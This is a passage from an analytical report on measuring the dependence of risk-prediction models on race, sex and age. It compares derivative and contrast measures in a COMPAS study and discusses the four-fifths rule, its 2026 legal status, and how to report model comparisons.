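| Race, derivative | 0.32 (0.19–0.50) | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race, contrast | 0.29 (0.18–0.40) | 0.08 (0.02–0.23) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex, derivative | 0.35 (0.23–0.49) | 0.01 (0.01–0.03) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex, contrast | 0.38 (0.25–0.55) | 0.11 (0.01–0.38) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge degree, derivative | 0 | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) | 0.11 (0.05–0.20) | 0.27 (0.18–0.40) | 0.19 (0.09–0.33) |
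| Charge degree, contrast | 0 | 0.11 (0.02–0.24) | 0.20 (0.09–0.33) | 0.25 (0.18–0.35) | 0.19 (0.09–0.34) |

SPT 10, FT 1 and FT 10 keep the same order under both measures, which Edström and colleagues find encouraging, but this is weak evidence. Three predictors have only six possible orders, so two unrelated measures would agree one time in six. The three also differ in only one weight, and any sensible measure should respond to it. For race and sex, FT 1 and SPT 10 tie at zero, so those rows show only that FT 10 is worse than the other two.

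The two measures agree less when Marginalize is included. On charge degree, FT 1 scores better than Marginalize on the derivative measure (0.11 versus 0.19) but about the same on the contrast measure (0.20 versus 0.19).

#### How much dependence FT 10 still has

The two measures differ more in how much dependence they find than in how they rank the models. Tuning removed about 94% of the network's dependence on race and 97% of its dependence on sex as measured by the derivative, but only 72% and 71% as measured by the contrast. For a defendant with a predicted risk near 50%, the remaining contrasts correspond to about 2 percentage points for race and 2.7 for sex, down from 7.2 and 9.5.

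In the unconstrained network, the derivative and the contrast are similar, as they would be for a nearly linear response. In FT 10, the contrast is four times the derivative for race and eleven times for sex, so the tuned network, like model A, must be steeper elsewhere than at people's own recorded values.

The training loss makes this possible, because it penalises the slope in race only at the values 0 and 1. Take any predictor that returns u₀(x) for one race and u₁(x) for the other, and define a new one for every r between 0 and 1:

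f(r, x) = (1 − s) · u₀(x) + s · u₁(x), where s = 3r² − 2r³.

As r goes from 0 to 1, so does s, and the slope of s is 6r(1 − r), which is zero at both ends. The new predictor has three properties:

- Every real person gets the same prediction as before.
- The slopes in prior offences and charge degree are the same as before for every real person.
- The slope in race is zero for every real person.

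If u is the unconstrained network, this predictor has no prediction loss, no loss for the allowed slopes and no loss for race. A flexible enough network could therefore get a perfect score on race without changing any decisions. The same method works for sex, but it's much harder to apply to age, which takes many values.

FT 10 exploited the gap in the loss only partly, since its contrasts still fell by about 70%. The other two tuned networks could have exploited the same gap, but their contrasts are zero to two decimals. FT 10 probably differs because of its heavy weight on allowed slopes. If prior offences raise the unconstrained network's logit more steeply for one race than for the other, the loss rewards FT 10 for keeping both slopes, which requires treating the two races differently.

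Edström and colleagues conclude that tuning a model for small derivatives may also make its contrasts small, but does not always do so, and that designers who want small contrasts should include contrasts in the loss. This seems right for binary attributes, where computing a contrast takes only two predictions per person.

#### Which differences lie within the intervals

Many of the differences that look clear by the derivative are much less clear by the contrast.

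| Predictors compared | Derivative intervals | Contrast intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained and FT 10, race | separate | overlap |
| Unconstrained and FT 10, sex | separate | overlap |
| FT 10 and FT 1, charge degree | separate | overlap |
| FT 10 and Marginalize, charge degree | separate | overlap |
| FT 10 and SPT 10, charge degree | separate | overlap |
| FT 1 and Marginalize, charge degree | overlap | overlap |
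| FT 1 and SPT 10, charge degree | overlap | overlap |
| Marginalize and SPT 10, charge degree | overlap | overlap |

On charge degree, the derivative separates FT 10 from all the other constrained predictors, and the contrast separates none of them from each other.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two predictors are equal. Each interval describes one predictor across the resamples, and the tuned networks start from copies of the unconstrained one, so their results probably rise and fall together. The interval for the difference between two predictors could be much narrower than their separate intervals suggest, but the study doesn't report intervals for differences.

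The intervals also describe the training method rather than a single trained network. FT 10's contrast for sex ranges from 0.01 to 0.38, so retraining on a slightly different sample can produce a network that barely depends on sex, or one that depends on it as much as the unconstrained network does on average. Because the derivative stays between 0.01 and 0.03, a designer who monitored only the derivative could not tell which kind of network retraining had produced.

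#### The best compromise depends on the measure

Edström and colleagues consider FT 10 the best compromise between removing forbidden influence and keeping allowed influence. They judged this by derivatives. Adding up the three features for which they computed both measures gives a different picture:

| Predictor | Sum of derivative losses | Sum of contrast losses |
|---|---|---|
| FT 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
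| FT 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Marginalize | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| SPT 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

FT 10 falls from first place to last under the contrast. It preserves the influence of charge degree best by either measure, but by the contrast this advantage is smaller than the dependence on race and sex that remains. The sums use equal weights, which are only one possible choice, although FT 10's training used them too. The sums also leave out age and prior offences, and the intervals are so wide that the order by contrast could easily change. Even so, the case for FT 10 depends on scoring it with the same quantity that its training minimised.

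The comparison's biggest gap is that it omits age. The researchers computed contrasts only for binary features, where derivatives make the least sense, so the results don't show whether the measures agree on a continuous attribute. We can't work out the age derivative by subtraction either, because the unconstrained network's overall loss for forbidden slopes is 0.60, less than the 0.67 total for race and sex. The overall figure must therefore come from a somewhat different calculation.

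The text experiments described earlier provide a little more evidence. Krishna and colleagues' human-judgement study applied gradients and word swaps to the same classifiers, but ranked individual predictions instead of models. Wang and colleagues found that gradients and similar explanations can identify biased hate-speech predictions but are unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. One possible reason is that gradient scales can differ between models. Within one model, a larger gradient usually means a larger effect, but a second model may have larger gradients everywhere simply because its outputs are more extreme.

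### The four-fifths rule

Courts and regulators have mostly used contrasts. The best-known American example is the four-fifths rule, or 80 percent rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

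The official text allows more judgment than the formula in Pessach and Shmueli's survey. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual.

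If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.6, but the 20-point difference has a standard error of 21 points. If another employer hires 60% of 5,000 men and 50% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold, but the difference is ten times its standard error. Under the text, the first employer may comply and the second may not.

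Because the rule uses a ratio, it can also rank employers differently from a subtraction:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.83 |
| Employer 2 | 10% | 7% | 3 points | 0.70 |

Employer 1 passes despite having a larger difference than employer 2, which fails. So two auditors who both use contrasts still have to agree on whether to divide or subtract.

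The rule measures the gap between groups in actual decisions. The COMPAS contrasts above measure direct effects on logits, so they don't show whether a predictor would pass. A predictor with no direct effect can fail badly, as the lender in the first section would with its ratio of 33%.

The rule also applies first to the whole selection process, so agencies usually don't ask the employer to evaluate each stage if the final hiring rates show no adverse impact. Suppose a screening model passes 70% of men and 50% of women, and interviewers then hire 30% of the remaining men and 42% of the remaining women. The model's ratio is 0.71, but the employer hires 21% of each group, so auditing the model alone would lead to a different conclusion than auditing the employer.

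The guidelines don't cover age discrimination, so the rule doesn't apply to age, the attribute for which derivatives are most useful. Extending it to age would require choosing an age difference. If the hiring rate falls by 1% of its value with each year of age, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.90 for applicants 10 years apart and 0.78 for applicants 25 years apart. The slope is the same in both cases, but only the second ratio is below four fifths.

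#### Its standing in 2026

The guidelines remained in force in early 2026, and National Law Review (2026) noted that their definition of a selection procedure is broad enough to include AI screening tools. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that prohibits job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

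The opinion is advice within the executive branch, not a court ruling, and it acknowledges that the guidelines remained in effect. It still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, and it expressly does not address age claims.

Other agencies have since acted. On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* says this has limited effect on private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. National Law Review adds that the rule would not change how other agencies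 apply the guidelines. As of early December, there appear to be no reports of a final rescission.

Employers would still have reason to compute selection rates without the guidelines. Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so that liability will outlast the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

Ranking models matters under this law because, even if an employer shows that its procedure is job-related, a challenger can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The guidelines also tell employers to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the requirement strictly, excluding alternatives that are less effective, more expensive, or of reasonably debatable effectiveness. On that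 reading, a tuned hiring model that was three points less accurate than the original, as FT 10 is in the COMPAS study, would probably not qualify, however much it reduced the gap.

### Reporting a comparison

Model comparisons should include both measures when the attribute is continuous, because each can miss dependence that the other would reveal. For a binary attribute, models should be ranked by the contrast. The derivative is still worth reporting if the designers used it in training, since a contrast several times larger than the derivative suggests that the network has learned something like model A.

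The report also has to name the attribute values and describe the people. For models D and E, it might state that 30% of the people in the file are under 25, and that predicted risk falls by an average of 0.012 per year of age under D and 0.004 under E. It might add that predicted risk falls by 0.20 under D and 0.16 under E between ages 20 and 60, but by 0 under D and 0.12 under E between ages 30 and 60. Readers can see from these figures that D treats the youngest people differently and ignores age after that. Reporting only that one model depends more on age than the other would hide this. If there's room, a plot of the average prediction at each age shows the same pattern without requiring a choice of which two ages to compare.

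The models need to be compared on the same people, the same pairs of protected-attribute values and the same output scale. Logits are convenient for networks, but greater confidence alone will make a model's contrasts larger in logits. If the scores are used to make decisions, the report should also give the share of decisions that change at the cut-off in use when the protected attribute is changed. It should list accuracy alongside the dependence measures, because a predictor that gives everyone the same score would rank first on both the derivative and contrast measures.

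When comparing two models, the useful interval is the one for the difference between their contrasts. Suppose each contrast has a standard deviation of 0.06 across resamples, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.027, compared with 0.085 if they were independent. A gap of 0.08 would be about three standard deviations in the first case and less than one in the second, although each model's own interval would be the same in both cases.

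If each resample was used for every model, the analyst can subtract one model's result from the other's within each resample and report the middle 95% of the differences, with no extra training. Counting how often each model does better also helps. With 1,000 resamples, Edström and colleagues could have reported how often FT 1 preserved the influence of charge degree better than Marginalize by each measure. This can't be determined from the two averages, 0.20 and 0.19.
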